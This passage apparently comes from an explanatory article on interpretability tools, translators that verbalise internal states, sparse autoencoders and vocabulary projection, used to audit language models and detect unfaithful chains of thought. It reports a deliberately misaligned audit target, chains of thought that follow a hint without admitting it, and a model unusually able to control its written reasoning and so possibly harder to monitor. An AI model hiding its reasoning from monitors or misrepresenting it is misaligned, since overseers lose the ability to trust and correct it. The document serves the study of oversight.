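The verbalizer was trained from a copy of the misaligned target, so it had also learned about the fictional study. Some of these readouts could have come from the verbalizer's own memory, as in Li and colleagues' reverse test, where a translator reported facts that only it had learned. This matters little to an auditor, who would be glad to find the secret in either copy, but it makes the successful audits weaker evidence that the verbalizer reads states accurately.

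Differences between layers suggest that the states did contribute. A verbalizer for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while one for a layer two-thirds of the way up mentioned only individual biases, even though both started with the same knowledge. But the researchers picked the earlier layer because previous work had found the concept there, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that information.

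### A rule for using readouts

Anthropic's working rule from these audits is to use readouts to form hypotheses, give more weight to recurring themes, and try to confirm them by other means before fully trusting them.

The verbalizer needed no question, which helped in the language case because it is hard to imagine anyone thinking to ask an oracle whether the model believed the user was Russian. The themes of readouts deserve more trust than their specific details, most of which are false. For example, when Opus 4.6 refused to help disguise evaluation prompts, the readouts suggested that it considered the request harmful, which fits its reply. But one of them mentioned "malware/backdoor code", which nobody had asked for.

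A detail's recurrence across readouts doesn't guarantee that it reflects the model's reasoning, because the same translator writes them all. In one case, researchers asked Opus 4.6 about animal welfare in a format borrowed from a published experiment, and the readouts mentioned Jones Foods, a fictional company in that experiment. Neither the prompt nor the model's reply mentioned the company, so the translator can't have recovered the name from that text. But early versions of Opus 4.6 had sometimes brought up Jones Foods unprompted, and the translator came from an early version, so it could have supplied the name every time.

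Independent confirmation is therefore the most important part of the rule, and Anthropic had much more of it for the language switching than for the grader.

Anthropic uses readouts mainly on individual transcripts, because translating every token would take too much compute. It used sparse-autoencoder features instead to search large numbers of transcripts from Mythos Preview's training.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, both still include analysis of model internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment. Such analysis covers probes and sparse autoencoders as well as translators, so its inclusion doesn't show how much the assessments now rely on readouts. The main alignment findings in both summaries come from behavioral tests and monitoring of internal use. The September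 card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. If so, a reliable way to read its internal states would be more valuable.

### Checking written reasoning against states

A related use of model internals is to detect when a written chain of thought misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use a variant of vocabulary projection for this, with no trained translator. For a state h at some middle layer, the word scores are

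softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the output matrix and norm is the model's final rescaling step. The matrix J estimates how a small change at that layer affects the top-layer states at the same position and later ones, averaged over ordinary text.

The researchers compare states from faithful and unfaithful answers to the same question, and find the words that best describe the difference at each layer and stage of the reasoning. A simple classifier then judges new chains of thought by how closely their states match those words. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5. The classifier averaged 0.749 with states from a small Qwen3 model and 0.737 with states from Llama 3.1 8B, while the best competing methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644.

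However, most of the reasoning came from models other than Qwen3 and Llama, whose states the detector used. Wang and colleagues fed the finished text to these two models, so the detector can't show what the original model computed. Most of the labels also depend on things visible in the text. In one dataset, for example, a chain of thought that follows a misleading hint counts as unfaithful if it doesn't acknowledge the hint. A good enough judge might spot this from the text alone, but the judges in the comparison were small models with their reasoning mode turned off. The detector may still be useful, but its results don't show that the states revealed anything beyond the text.

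### How much applies to latent reasoning

The audits do include some reasoning that the models never wrote down. The clearest example is the 491 that Opus 4.6 worked out while reading the question, because the attribution graph shows that the result was in the states and influenced the answer. But 491 is a single result, and neither the published readouts nor the published graph shows the steps that produced it. The other successes concern broad beliefs, such as "the user is Russian" or "this is a test".

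Such beliefs can persist over hundreds of tokens, so it makes sense to look for recurring themes. But a Coconut or CODI model may have only six continuous thoughts, and an intermediate result may appear in just one of them. An auditor who ignored anything that appeared only once could easily discard the correct step.

The methods used to confirm the readouts may not transfer easily to continuous thoughts either. Anthropic trained its sparse autoencoders on the states of text-reasoning models, so researchers would have to train new ones or check whether the existing ones work on continuous thoughts. The auditors could also spot many false details by comparing readouts with a long written transcript, which continuous thoughts don't produce.
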